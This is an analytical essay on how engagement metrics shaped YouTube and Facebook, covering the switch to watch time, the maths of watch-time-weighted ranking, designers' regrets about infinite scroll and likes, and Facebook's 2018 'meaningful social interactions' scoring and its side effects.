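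Watch time was a better measure than views, because someone who abandons a misleading video after ten seconds is probably annoyed. But a person who keeps watching isn't necessarily happy, and someone watching compulsively would count as one of YouTube's most satisfied viewers. Defining people who watched longer as "happier" meant that no test result could reveal the mistake.

After six months of argument, YouTube switched its recommendations from views to watch time on 15 March 2012. Views fell by about 20% in a day, and YouTube would have rejected the change if it had judged it by views. It kept the change because its managers had already agreed to judge it by watch time. They reached that agreement through argument, with some data, rather than through the tests that the metric was meant to decide.

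That August, YouTube told video makers it was now favouring videos that increased a person's total viewing time, including time spent on whatever they watched afterwards. It summed up the results as "primarily less clicking, more watching". YouTube extended the change to search in the autumn, after what it called positive experimental results, so the metric now also applied to queries like the one about the bow tie.

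Outside reports of the results conflict. Business Insider reported that average watch time had reached four minutes by May 2012, up from one minute a year earlier. Softpedia gave a similar figure of 3.95 minutes per video, but reported that the average was already 3.39 minutes in January, before the March switch. Softpedia also reported that total time spent on the site had fallen, whereas YouTube says it rose immediately. YouTube had the complete logs, but also a reason to present the change as a success.

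Minutes per video is a poor way to settle this, because it can rise while total watch time falls. Suppose someone clicks on five misleading videos for 12 seconds each, then watches a good one for ten minutes. They have watched 11 minutes over six videos, or less than two minutes per video. If YouTube takes them straight to the good one, they watch for only ten minutes, but the average rises to ten minutes per video.

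In November 2012, YouTube set itself the goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level at the time. Efrati independently reported the target in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts* and said it would equal about 20% of the time people spent watching television. Goodrow says that just before the announcement the managers chose 2016, because they thought 2015 was too soon and 2017 "sounded weird". From then on, he says, they "never did anything without measuring impact on watch time". Goodrow had told his manager that he would resign if YouTube missed the deadline.

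YouTube accepted a drop in watch time when it stopped recommending what Goodrow calls trashy, tabloid-style videos, such as one called "World's Worst Parents" with a thumbnail of a baby in a pot on the stove. After three weeks, watch time had fallen by half a percent, but the company kept the change. After three months, watch time in the affected group had recovered and was higher than before. A three-week test judged by watch time alone would have led YouTube to keep recommending the videos and, by Goodrow's account, miss the later increase.

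YouTube reached a billion hours of viewing a day in October 2016, and Goodrow (2017), in *You know what's cool?*, announced it as a measure of people's enjoyment. The total depends on both the number of viewers and how long each one watches, so it doesn't show how much individual viewing had grown. Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, writes in *Stretch* that the company's research found more room for growth in attracting new viewers than in "getting teenage boys to watch twice as much YouTube". She also calls the billion-hour goal a religion at the company, "to the exclusion of nearly all else".

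Bloomberg later reported that YouTube's leaders were so focused on viewing time and other engagement that they failed to act on warnings from inside the company about extreme and misleading videos. Fortune (2019) reports that critics inside and outside YouTube said the focus on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. These complaints are about what people watched, so they don't establish whether people watched for longer than they wanted.

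### How a model learns to rank by watch time

After the target metric changed from views to watch time, engineers still had to get software to rank videos by it. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes how Google later did this. One model narrows YouTube's catalogue to a few hundred candidates for a given user, and a second ranks them. The second model learns from past impressions, which are times when YouTube showed someone a video they could click on.

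The ranking model uses a variant of logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability p of an event. The odds of the event are p / (1 − p). Suppose YouTube showed a video N times to similar users and k of them clicked. Ordinary logistic regression would fit a probability of k / N, which gives odds of k / (N − k). Ranking by those odds would put the videos most likely to be clicked first, which is the approach YouTube had wanted to replace.

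Covington and Adams changed how much each example counts in training. An impression without a click has a weight of 1, and an impression with a click has a weight equal to the time the person then spent watching, T. For the N impressions in the example, training looks for the p that minimises this error:

−(T₁ + … + Tₖ) log p − (N − k) log(1 − p)

The error is smallest where its slope with respect to p is zero, which happens when

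(T₁ + … + Tₖ) / p = (N − k) / (1 − p)

Rearranging gives the odds:

p / (1 − p) = (T₁ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

Now divide the top and bottom of the right-hand side by N. The top becomes the average watch time per impression, counting zero for people who didn't click. This is the expected watch time, E[T]. The bottom becomes 1 − P, where P is the share of impressions that led to a click:

odds = E[T] / (1 − P)

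When few people click, 1 − P is close to 1 and the odds are approximately the expected watch time. The model's raw output is the logarithm of the odds, so taking its exponential gives a number YouTube can use to rank videos.

For example, suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. The first has a misleading thumbnail and gets 100 clicks, but people who click watch for only one minute on average. The second gets 50 clicks, and people watch for four minutes on average. Ordinary logistic regression would give odds of 0.11 for the first and 0.05 for the second, so the misleading video would rank higher. Weighting each click by the minutes watched changes the odds to 100 / 900, or 0.11, for the first and 200 / 950, or 0.21, for the second. The true averages are 0.10 and 0.20 minutes per impression, so the approximation is close and the order is right. The approximation would be much worse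 if clicks were common, since at a click rate of 50% the odds would be double the expected watch time.

The real model shares its parameters across many users and videos, so it doesn't fit any single group as exactly as in this derivation. But the derivation shows that the model learns to estimate minutes watched. A minute that someone tried not to spend watching has the same weight in training as any other.

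### Three levels of selection

YouTube used tests to help decide which changes to keep, and training adjusted the numbers inside its models. Designs also spread when companies copied one another. All three processes can favour some designs or settings over others, but they differ in how they work and in the opportunities they give people to foresee the results.

When a company uses tests to choose features, it compares versions of a product, such as a feed with story bumping and one without. It keeps the version that does better on the target metric, along with whatever else was part of that version. People choose which versions to propose and which metric to judge them by, and they can overrule the result, as YouTube did with the tabloid-style videos. Unlike genetic mutations, proposals are not random. If a team notices that removing stopping points tends to win tests, it will probably suggest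 removing more of them. The team is then beginning to intend an effect that was at first only selected through testing.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the thousands or millions of numbers that determine its predictions. The software repeatedly calculates how small changes in these numbers would affect the model's error on past data, then shifts them to reduce that error. This is selection only in a loose sense, because the software calculates an improvement instead of producing many rival models and discarding the worse ones. People choose the data, the error measure and the model's general design, but nobody sets the individual parameters or can easily say what each one does.

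Training of this kind rewards accurate prediction. A model that correctly predicts that someone will watch for forty minutes has a low error whether or not that person wants to watch that long. The prediction raises watch time only when the ranking software uses it to decide what to show. People's responses to what they are shown then become new training data, so earlier recommendations affect what the model learns next. By contrast, a system trained to maximise engagement over weeks or months might learn to change people's habits.

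The first two levels overlap. Covington and Adams say they relied on live A/B tests to make the final decision about a model, because results on past data did not always match results with real users. A model whose parameters fit past behaviour well could therefore still perform worse than its predecessor in a live test.

When companies copy one another, they choose among the designs on the market, and the designs they imitate persist. Pull-to-refresh spread from a single Twitter app, and shopping-cart recommendations spread from Amazon. Companies that copy a design can usually see only the design itself, not the test results behind it. They may copy a feature because it looks convenient, because users have come to expect it, or because the company that has it is doing well. In the last case, the feature may have had little to do with that company's success. If McAuley is right about TikTok,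 a rival that copied its scoring formula would still lack the data and the audience that gave TikTok its advantage.

A company that copies a design can run its own test before keeping it, in which case it is again selecting designs by a target metric. But designs can also become common without anyone comparing them. If apps that hold people's attention longer earn more from advertising and outlast their competitors, their features will become more common as the other apps close, including features that didn't help them survive.

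## The inventors who disowned the results

From about 2016, several people who had built scrolling designs, buttons and recommendation software began to say publicly that the results had been bad. They disagree about whether anyone foresaw those results. Much of the public evidence about what the designers intended comes from interviews they gave years later, since A/B tests can identify only which version raised a metric.

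### Designers who say they did not foresee the effects

Loren Brichter, who designed pull-to-refresh, told Paul Lewis in *'Our minds can be hijacked'* (The Guardian, 6 October 2017) that the gesture and Twitter were both addictive, and that he regretted the downsides. He said he had not been mature enough to think about such things while working on them. He was puzzled that the gesture had survived, since apps could by then update themselves, and compared it to the "close door" button that people like to push in a lift whose doors close anyway.

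Four years earlier, in late 2013, the design site Co.Design argued that pull-to-refresh had outlived its purpose. Brichter agreed that it should change, because using it only for refreshing was too limiting. He seems to have started worrying about addiction later, which fits his claim that it hadn't occurred to him when he built the gesture.

Justin Rosenstein, who worked on Facebook's Like button, told Lewis that likes were "bright dings of pseudo-pleasure" and that people often build things with good intentions that turn out to have bad consequences. In the 2020 documentary *The Social Dilemma*, he said the team had wanted to spread positivity, and that teenagers getting depressed over too few likes was "nowhere on our radar". Leah Pearlman, who also worked on the button and later became an illustrator, told Vice in 2017 that when her comics began to get fewer likes, she bought advertising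 to get the attention back.

The history of the Like button supports its inventors up to a point. Facebook delayed it partly because it feared that likes would replace comments, so the team probably wasn't planning to make people dependent on a count. But Rosenstein left Facebook in 2008, before the button was released, so he has no first-hand knowledge of why the company kept it.

Chris Wetherell led the team that built Twitter's retweet button in 2009. Before that, people passed on a tweet by copying it and typing "RT" in front. He told Alex Kantrowitz of BuzzFeed News in July 2019 that he had expected the button to help groups that were rarely heard reach more people. But when he watched the first mobs use it, he thought, "We might have just handed a 4-year-old a loaded weapon." His regret is about harassment and false claims. The button is a good example of a convenience with effects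 its designer didn't expect, but his account has little bearing on whether people used Twitter for longer than they wanted.

By 2017, Brichter, Rosenstein and Pearlman had all taken steps to restrict their own use. Brichter blocked certain websites, Rosenstein had an assistant set up parental controls to stop him from installing apps on his phone, and Pearlman used a browser extension that hid her News Feed. Needing such measures is close to the definition of compulsive use, and these three understood the products better than most. But a reporter writing about regret will naturally interview people who feel it, so they may not be typical of the designers. Hugh Williams, whose team at Microsoft probably had infinite scroll first, told its story in 2012 as an example of how ideas become inventions.

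### Aza Raskin's account

Raskin has said more than any of the others. In July 2018 he told the BBC's Panorama that he had not set out to addict people and felt guilty about it. He blamed the pressure companies were under to raise funding and share prices by increasing the time users spent. The following June he wrote in a tweet, quoted in Opal's *Infinite scroll is a lot more than just a simple UX design*, that making something easy to use doesn't make it best for the user or for humanity.

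Raskin gave a fuller account in NPR's *Why infinite scroll's inventor wants to kill his creation*, first published on 7 April 2026. He said that after inventing infinite scroll, he went to Twitter, Google and other companies and told them it was a more efficient interface. He said he was "blind" to the fact that in technology "incentives eat intentions". He compared the design to a wine glass that keeps refilling, so that people drink more because they never reach the bottom and notice. Raskin had found himself slipping away to the bathroom during dinner to scroll, and eventually wrote software to stop himself.

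"Blind" is a little strong. Humanized had pointed out in 2006 that readers often left at the end of a page, so the company knew that removing page breaks would keep some of them. It apparently didn't consider that some of those readers would have been better off leaving.

"Incentives eat intentions" describes a process of selection. Raskin argues that anything that lowers engagement also lowers a company's share price and its employees' bonuses, and helps its competitors. A design that holds people's attention would then survive regardless of what its inventor wanted. But in the same interview he says internal memos and emails show that executives "knew exactly what they were doing". If so, some of them may have intended the effect, and incentives would explain why they chose it.

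Raskin testified in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta in February 2026 as a fact witness, not an expert, but he has no first-hand knowledge of what executives knew. In Center for Humane Technology's *Why the Meta Verdicts Are a Big Deal*, he tells Tristan Harris that Meta's lawyers objected whenever he moved from his own experience to the effects of incentives. Swift (2026), in *'Infinite scroll' inventor tells N.M. Meta jury he fell prey to its*, reports that he generally avoided the word "addiction" when he testified, though he used it freely on NPR.

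In July 2026 he testified again, in Tennessee's lawsuit against Meta. According to Law360's *Instagram Could Easily Disrupt User Permascrolling, Jury Told*, he said it had taken him "less than 10 lines of code" to create a time delay that broke his infinite-scrolling habit. He had told NPR that the effect was like slow wi-fi on a plane, where Instagram takes a while to load and people do something else. On the podcast he proposed that courts make Meta add 100 or 200 milliseconds to its loading times, and reduce the delay as its conduct improved.

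The testimony is good evidence that Meta could have added friction, such as a delay, without rebuilding its product. The delay would cost Meta money by lowering engagement. That was a more likely obstacle than writing the code, and it is why Raskin thinks courts should impose the delay.

Raskin's experience with the delay can't show how much scrolling is compulsive. A delay makes all use less attractive, including use people are happy with. Raskin cites an Amazon finding that every extra 100 milliseconds of loading time cost it 1% of revenue, and presumably most of those lost sales were things people wanted to buy. He also tried the delay on himself, knowing what it was for and hoping it would work.

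NPR's interviewer suggested to Raskin that some people would see his proposals as a nanny state telling companies to make their products worse. He replied that people had said much the same about seat belts. The comparison works better for children who are being harmed than for adults who like their feeds as they are. Raskin had chosen his own delay, and a company could offer that choice without slowing the app for everybody.

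Raskin also described himself as an inventor of infinite scroll to a New Mexico jury, Salvatore (2026) reports in *'Lifetimes Wasted' From Scrolling Tech, Meta's NM Jury Hears*. Meta's lawyer said someone else had published a blog post about inventing it a couple of months earlier. Raskin recalls answering that this was "sort of great", since it absolved him of some of his guilt. He doesn't say whose post it was, but Microsoft had released its version that March.

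Raskin's reputation depends partly on this story. He and Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against the harmful effects of social media, and he is a more persuasive advocate as the repentant inventor of infinite scroll than he would be as one of several people who had the idea. His account of his motives may still be true, and it matches what Humanized wrote at the time.

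But Raskin's motives explain very little about Instagram or TikTok. The radio presenter Morris (2026) remarks in *Newsletter* that if Raskin hadn't invented infinite scroll, somebody else would have, and Microsoft already had. Raskin doesn't say whether his visits to Twitter and Google persuaded either company to adopt it. Even if they did, the companies had their own reasons for keeping it.

### The lifetimes estimates

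Raskin has also tried to estimate how much time infinite scroll wastes. Morris gives his figure as 200,000 human lifetimes a day, or about six million a month. In an undated interview with Masters of Scale, Raskin put it at half a million a month, one-twelfth as much.

A life of 80 years lasts about 700,000 hours, so the first estimate works out as follows:

200,000 × 700,000 = 140 billion hours a day

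140 billion / 8.2 billion people ≈ 17 hours per person per day

Everyone alive would have to scroll for 17 hours a day. If only social media's roughly five billion users were counted, each would have to scroll for 28 hours a day.

The monthly estimate gives a more believable number:

500,000 × 700,000 / 30 ≈ 11.7 billion hours a day

11.7 billion / 5 billion users ≈ 2.3 hours per user per day

Surveys put average social media use at a little over two hours a day, so half a million lifetimes a month is roughly all the time people spend on social media, including messages to friends and videos they went looking for. Counting all of it as waste caused by infinite scroll means assuming that nobody wanted any of it and that people would have spent no time there if feeds had used numbered pages.

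Johann Hari's book *Stolen Focus* (2022) gives some of the reasoning behind the 200,000 figure. Hari writes that Raskin assumed, as a low estimate, that infinite scroll makes people spend 50% more time on sites such as Twitter, and calculated that this came to 200,000 *more* lifetimes a day. Morris instead describes them as lifetimes "wasted every day to infinite scrolling". Hari's narrower wording covers only the time that infinite scroll adds, which makes the number even harder to believe.

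If infinite scroll raised use by 50%, it would account for a third of current use. A third of half a million lifetimes a month is about 167,000, or some 47 minutes a day for each user. That monthly total is fairly close to 200,000, so someone may have written "day" instead of "month" early on. This is only a guess, and the 50% was Raskin's assumption, not an experimental result.

The half-million figure has a weaker basis. Raskin said, "I don't remember the exact number now, but it's something like half a million". The podcast's editors left out the first part and called the figure his estimate in the summary above the transcript.

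Raskin also told NPR that the engineers behind these apps have run "hundreds of millions of tests". Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft have each reported running more than about 20,000 experiments a year. At 20,000 a year, one company would need 5,000 years to run a hundred million. He may have been counting each time a user saw a test version. His account of what he built and why is much more reliable than his numbers.

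### Insiders who objected at the time

Tristan Harris and Guillaume Chaslot say they recognised the problem while working at Google. Harris recorded his concerns at the time in a slide presentation, *A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention*, which he wrote in February 2013 and sent to a few colleagues. It reached thousands of employees, and Google made him a design ethicist. People at Google had therefore read a warning about designs that take up people's attention two years before YouTube turned autoplay on by default, but the slides don't show whether the people who decided on autoplay had read them or agreed.

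In *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, a talk at Stanford after he left Google, Harris (2017) argued that human brains are no match for the engineers and designers competing for their attention. On the 2026 podcast he said that "all of this" had been predictable from the incentives he and Raskin laid out in 2013. "All" is an overstatement, since the New Mexico case was largely about adults preying on children. But if Raskin understood the incentives by 2013, he had failed to see them for seven years at most. A company that adopted infinite scroll after 2013 would have had a harder time claiming that nobody could have known.

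Chaslot worked on YouTube's recommendations during three years at Google, which dismissed him in 2013. Google said it dismissed him over his performance, while he says it was because he had pushed for changes. In February 2018 he told The Guardian that watch time had been the priority and that the company treated everything else as a distraction. Chaslot may have a grievance over his dismissal, but Cristos Goodrow, who led the change to watch time and is proud of it, says much the same about how completely YouTube based its decisions on the metric.

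Chaslot went further in June 2019, when he told The Next Web that YouTube had built its AI to get people addicted and that recommendations "were designed to waste your time". This attributes a purpose to his former colleagues, whereas his earlier statement described a priority he had seen at work. Goodrow's account contradicts the later claim, since he seems to have sincerely believed that people who watched longer were happier. Harris said that month, in a remark quoted by Willison (2019), that if YouTube wants people to watch more, it will always steer them towards "Crazytown", meaning extreme videos. Harris had worked on Google's email software, so he was an outside critic of YouTube.

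### Parker and Palihapitiya on what Facebook knew

Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, gave a different account from Rosenstein and Pearlman's. In an interview with Mike Allen at an Axios event in Philadelphia on 8 November 2017, he said the thinking behind Facebook and the apps that followed it was about how to consume "as much of your time and conscious attention as possible". He said likes and comments gave people a little hit of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, so that they would post more and get more likes and comments. He called this exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology, and said that he, Mark Zuckerberg, Instagram's co-founder Kevin Systrom and others "understood this consciously" and did it anyway.

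If Parker's memory is right, the founders wanted people's time and knowingly exploited a weakness to get it, and the design worked as they expected. The Spinoff's *Doomed by design* goes slightly further, reporting that Parker said Facebook was designed to feel addictive. Wanting as much of someone's time as possible is different from wanting them to stay when they are trying to leave, though a person who sets out to exploit a weakness probably doesn't care much about the difference. Parker did say he had not understood what a network of one or two billion people would do to society.

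The main difficulty with Parker's account is that he stopped being president before Facebook had a News Feed, and years before it had a Like button, so he can't have been describing how the company designed either while he held that job. He may have remained close enough to know, or he may have been explaining the early Facebook in terms he learned later. He was also speaking for Zuckerberg and Systrom, who had not said this themselves. The people who built the Like button could have meant it kindly while executives above them thought mainly about attention.

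Chamath Palihapitiya, who had run Facebook's user growth team, told an audience at Stanford's business school the same month that he felt "tremendous guilt". He said he and his colleagues had told themselves that there probably wouldn't be any really bad unintended consequences, but in the back of their minds "we kind of knew something bad could happen". By this account, they had only a vague suspicion. In December, after the talk had made headlines, he wrote that he believed Facebook was a force for good in the world. The first statement is probably closer to what he thought, because it was embarrassing to make, while the second repaired a relationship.

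### Builders who defend the features

Andrew Bosworth, who helped build Facebook's News Feed and worked on the Like button, is still an executive at the company. In an internal memo of December 2019, which The New York Times published a week later, he compared Facebook to sugar rather than nicotine. Sugar is delicious, he wrote, but best in moderation, and people should be free to decide how much they have. He also thought algorithms mostly expose desires people already have. Bosworth may be right that most users can manage their own consumption. But if ranking software detects what people crave and companies keep whatever raises engagement in tests, they could end up choosing features that people have trouble resisting, without anyone intending to.

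Nir Eyal's *Hooked* (2014), a handbook for companies that want to build habit-forming products, takes a position oddly close to Parker's. Eyal described people who open YouTube, Facebook or Twitter for a few minutes and are still scrolling an hour later, and wrote that this was "just as their designers intended". But he told designers that nobody should blame them for making good products, just as nobody blames a baker for making delicious treats. Eyal taught these techniques but had not designed the feeds he was writing about, so his remark about their designers' intentions is second-hand.

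At the New Mexico trial, Zuckerberg denied having the kind of intention Parker had attributed to him. *That's not what we're trying to do* (Lee, 2026) reports that he rejected claims that Facebook and Instagram are addictive. He also defended the company at a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026. He had an obvious interest in denying the charge, but he knows his own intentions better than Parker does.

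Tessa Lyons, Instagram's vice-president of product, conceded more when she defended the company in Tennessee on 24 August 2026. According to MLex (2026), she told jurors that Meta knew some teenagers were using Instagram more than they wanted to, and had responded with tools that gave them and their parents more control. She came very close to admitting that Meta knew about compulsive use, but not that Meta wanted it. Raskin says that expert after expert in New Mexico dismissed such measures as "too little, too late".

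Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, had told the Tennessee jury a month earlier that competition from TikTok and Snapchat pushed the company to prioritise Reels, its short-video feed, and to avoid researching how features such as infinite scroll affected young users (Swift, 2026, *Competitive pressure on Meta sidelined addiction concerns, Tenn. jury hears*). Bejar had worked at Meta, so he was better placed than Raskin to know why the company kept infinite scroll.

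## Changing the metric, 2018 to 2025

Interviews can show what designers wanted, but not why companies kept the features they built. A change of target metric is better evidence of that, because it resembles the interventions Sober recommends. If a company kept a feed design because it raised viewing time, the design should start losing to alternatives once the company judges it by a different metric. If the product hardly changes, either the old metric hadn't shaped it or the new one favors the same designs.

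Companies can change a metric at several levels. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a company's topline goals, such as daily active users, from its teams' six-to-twelve-month goals. It also separates the measures companies use to decide whether to launch a feature, usually after a week or two of testing, from the values inside the ranking formula. In 2018 Facebook changed its teams' goal and its ranking formula, but its managers still cared how many people came back each day.

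### Facebook's reasons for the change

On 11 January 2018, Facebook announced that News Feed would start to favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the software would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher up. The feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and publishers, including their videos. Mark Zuckerberg said research had found passive watching to be worse for well-being than interacting with people. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to get more out of it.

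Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a less publicised motive in internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. Likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017. Posts that people wrote themselves had been declining for years, and the company feared that users might eventually leave. A data scientist later admitted that Facebook's teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected that professional video was crowding out personal posts.

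In an internal training video, a Facebook employee gave two reasons to reduce compulsive use. The employee said that Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn its users into zombies, and that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them". The second reason is commercial, and it depends on that prediction being right. If people stay even when the app is bad for them, the company has only the ethical reason to reduce compulsive use.

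### Fifty million hours a day

Facebook had started giving up viewing time before it announced the new metric. In its results for the last quarter of 2017, Facebook (2018) reported that it had begun showing fewer viral videos, and that its changes had cut time spent on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. During Facebook's *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, Zuckerberg told investors that this was about 5% of the total. With 1.4 billion daily users, the loss per person was:

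50 million × 60 / 1.4 billion ≈ 2.1 minutes a day

The same figures imply that people had been spending about a billion hours a day on Facebook, or 43 minutes each. A 5% loss is very large for A/B testing, where companies celebrate much smaller gains. A company that judged changes only by time spent would have rejected these.

But Facebook didn't expect the lost minutes to be worth much. Zuckerberg said on the call that people who come across a viral video are more likely to skip an ad, and that time spent interacting with others in News Feed was more valuable. The main driver of the business, he said, had "never been time spent by itself". Advertising revenue that quarter was 48% higher than a year earlier, with the average price per ad up 43% and the number of ads shown up only 4%. These figures don't show that the cut cost nothing, since revenue might have grown faster without it. Reuters'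 *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage* quoted an analyst who took Facebook to be saying that the declines in engagement were not meaningful.

The number of daily Facebook users in the United States and Canada also fell by 700,000, its first ever decline, and the company said its quality changes had contributed. Facebook was therefore willing to lose some engagement, at least when it thought the lost hours had little commercial value and that passive video was weakening the rest of the product. It chose which hours to cut by the type of video, without asking which users had been trying to stop watching. Some of the 50 million hours were probably unwanted, but nobody has published an estimate of how many.

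### Points for interactions

Facebook then took just over a month to decide how many points each kind of interaction was worth, according to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the leaked documents. The company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful. It also analysed experiments in which some posts got a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post after receiving each kind of response. The points therefore reflected Facebook's need for more posts as well as what people found meaningful.

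A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", was worth 5, as was a reshare with no added text. An event RSVP was worth 15, though Hagey and Horwitz list some RSVPs at 30. "Significant" comments, messages and reshares were worth 30. A comment counted as significant if it had at least about five different words. Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group or 0.3 for strangers.

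Those points defined the metric. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reconstructs how Facebook also used them to rank posts. Facebook put them into the general scoring formula as the value of each action, then adjusted the total for closeness.

Suppose one of a user's two friends has posted a holiday photo and the other a complaint about a school closure. The old values and all the probabilities in this example are invented.

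| Action | Old value | 2018 value | Probability for photo | Probability for complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Emoji reaction | 1 | 5 | 2% | 4% |
| Significant comment | 2 | 30 | 1% | 4% |

Old score for the photo: 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.24

Old score for the complaint: 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.17

New score for the photo: 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.60

New score for the complaint: 0.05 + 0.20 + 1.20 = 1.45

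The complaint now ranks above the photo, which used to come first, although neither post has changed and the user is still four times as likely to like the photo. If the complaint came from a stranger, the multiplier of 0.3 would reduce its score to 0.44, and the photo would rank first again. If it came from a member of the same group, it would score 0.73 and still rank above the photo. The multipliers could keep strangers' quarrels out of the feed, but they did much less to limit quarrels among people who knew each other.

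### What the new metric did

The product changed with its target. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018, the new ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. They also report that time on the platform declined, as Facebook had predicted. Metz, citing an internal note from November 2019, reports that time spent looking at News Feed rose. Both could be true if people watched less video elsewhere on Facebook, but neither account establishes whether they did.

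Facebook said it changed its ranking to improve well-being, and it tested whether the change had done so. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2018 survey of 100,000 people that compared users of the new ranking with a group that Facebook had kept on the old one for six months. The survey found no difference in general well-being. In another test that year, the share of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. Ranking changes seldom move such broad measures enough for a survey to detect, so a small benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed.

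Facebook also kept checking how the new metric affected use of the product. Metz reports that in April 2018 the company found it was losing daily users on Android phones in India because of MSI. By the end of September it had switched to a mixture of MSI and recommended video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions", and that ranking public content was a better strategy.

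Facebook thus treated MSI much as it treated features, keeping the metric where it raised daily use and diluting it where it didn't. The points for comments and reactions changed what people saw, but Facebook chose those points partly by whether people returned to the app, which was a more lasting target.

### Warnings about divisive posts

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisiveness. He cited a BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. The metric gave a long comment 30 times the weight of a like, whether the comment was furious or kind.

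Peretti had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher looked into it that November and found that negative comments on links to BuzzFeed were associated with more clicks, as they were for 13 other popular publishers and sites. The researcher warned that some publishers would respond by pursuing profit at the expense of their readers' well-being.

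In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported similar complaints from political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. This is the party's own estimate, and it is easier for a party to blame an algorithm than to admit that it chose to post more negative content. Facebook's spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions were growing long before Facebook existed. The complaints are better evidence that the ranking changed what publishers and parties chose to post than that it divided whole countries.

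Arguments could earn a post comments, which raised the metric, so they were not incidental like the colours in Sober's toy. The ranking could favour arguments even if nobody at Facebook wanted them.

A standard A/B test would have missed much of this. If a newspaper starts writing angrier headlines because they do well under the new ranking, users in the control group, who still have the old ranking, see those headlines too, so the test understates the effect. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) argues for studying longer periods partly because news organisations adapt to changes in ranking.

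Facebook knew about the problem by 2020, but it still weighed at least one of the fixes its staff proposed against the effect on the metric. The ranking gave extra credit to posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. In spring 2020 Facebook removed that credit for civic and health information, after early tests showed that this reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change. In an April 2020 memo she described Zuckerberg as open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

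### The angry reaction

Starting in 2017, Facebook counted every emoji reaction as five likes. Nieman Lab (2021), citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that an employee asked at the time whether this would fill News Feed with more controversial than agreeable content. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. A proposal that year to reduce the weight of reactions failed at the last moment, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*.

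Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to 1.5 points in 2020 and then planned to cut it to zero from about 1 October. Metz quotes a proposal from that July for which staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". After the weight went to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their level of activity didn't change.

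If activity really didn't change, the extra points for anger had brought Facebook no measurable benefit, and the anger they promoted was, in this report's terms, a side effect that Facebook could have removed earlier without apparent loss. But the importance of those points is easy to exaggerate. The Cato Institute noted that "love" had the same weight as "angry" and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often. In the example above, removing all the points for reactions would lower the complaint's score only from 1.45 to 1.25, because most of its score comes from comments.

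In 2020 Facebook reduced the weight for reshares to 1.5 but kept the weight for comments high. Narayanan suspects that this gave a further advantage to posts that provoke people into commenting, in which case the fix would have partly recreated the problem. He doesn't have documents to confirm this.

### When short and long tests disagree

A company that refuses to lose engagement also has to decide how long to wait before measuring it. In a long A/B test, Facebook compared users who got more notifications with users who got fewer. At first the users with fewer notifications used Facebook less, but over a year the result reversed. Narayanan, who describes the experiment, doesn't give the number of users or the size of either effect.

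An invented example shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose an app sends one group ten notifications a day, which bring each person back once a day on average. It sends another group only the three most useful ones, which bring each person back 0.6 times a day. A two-week test would show the lighter schedule producing 40% fewer of these visits. Now suppose 5% of the people still receiving ten notifications switch them off in annoyance each month, while nobody in the other group does. After ten months the first group's average has also fallen to about 0.6, and from then on the lighter schedule produces more visits.

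Some notifications may add nothing even in the short run, because the person was about to open the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes a separate Instagram project to reduce these. An earlier model had chosen notifications by how likely people were to click on them. The new one estimated how much difference each notification would make, and Instagram sent only those with a large estimated difference. Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications as a result, and engagement did not decline.

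Tests of content quality have shown similar reversals. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which Facebook switched off some of the ranking terms that held back low-quality posts, mainly clickbait and pages stuffed with ads, for a randomly chosen group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube's decision to stop recommending tabloid-style videos looked bad after three weeks but good after three months.

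Running a test for longer doesn't always favour the less engaging option. When Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2018, their time on the site was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In experiments in 2020, such feeds reduced average time spent over three months by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Whatever people disliked about ranked feeds, they kept using them more than chronological ones during these tests.

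Long tests are also expensive. Narayanan points out that a platform makes countless changes in six months and can't test each for that long, so most decisions still depend on results from the first week or two. Even year-long tests wouldn't catch a feature that keeps people coming back for years against their own wishes.

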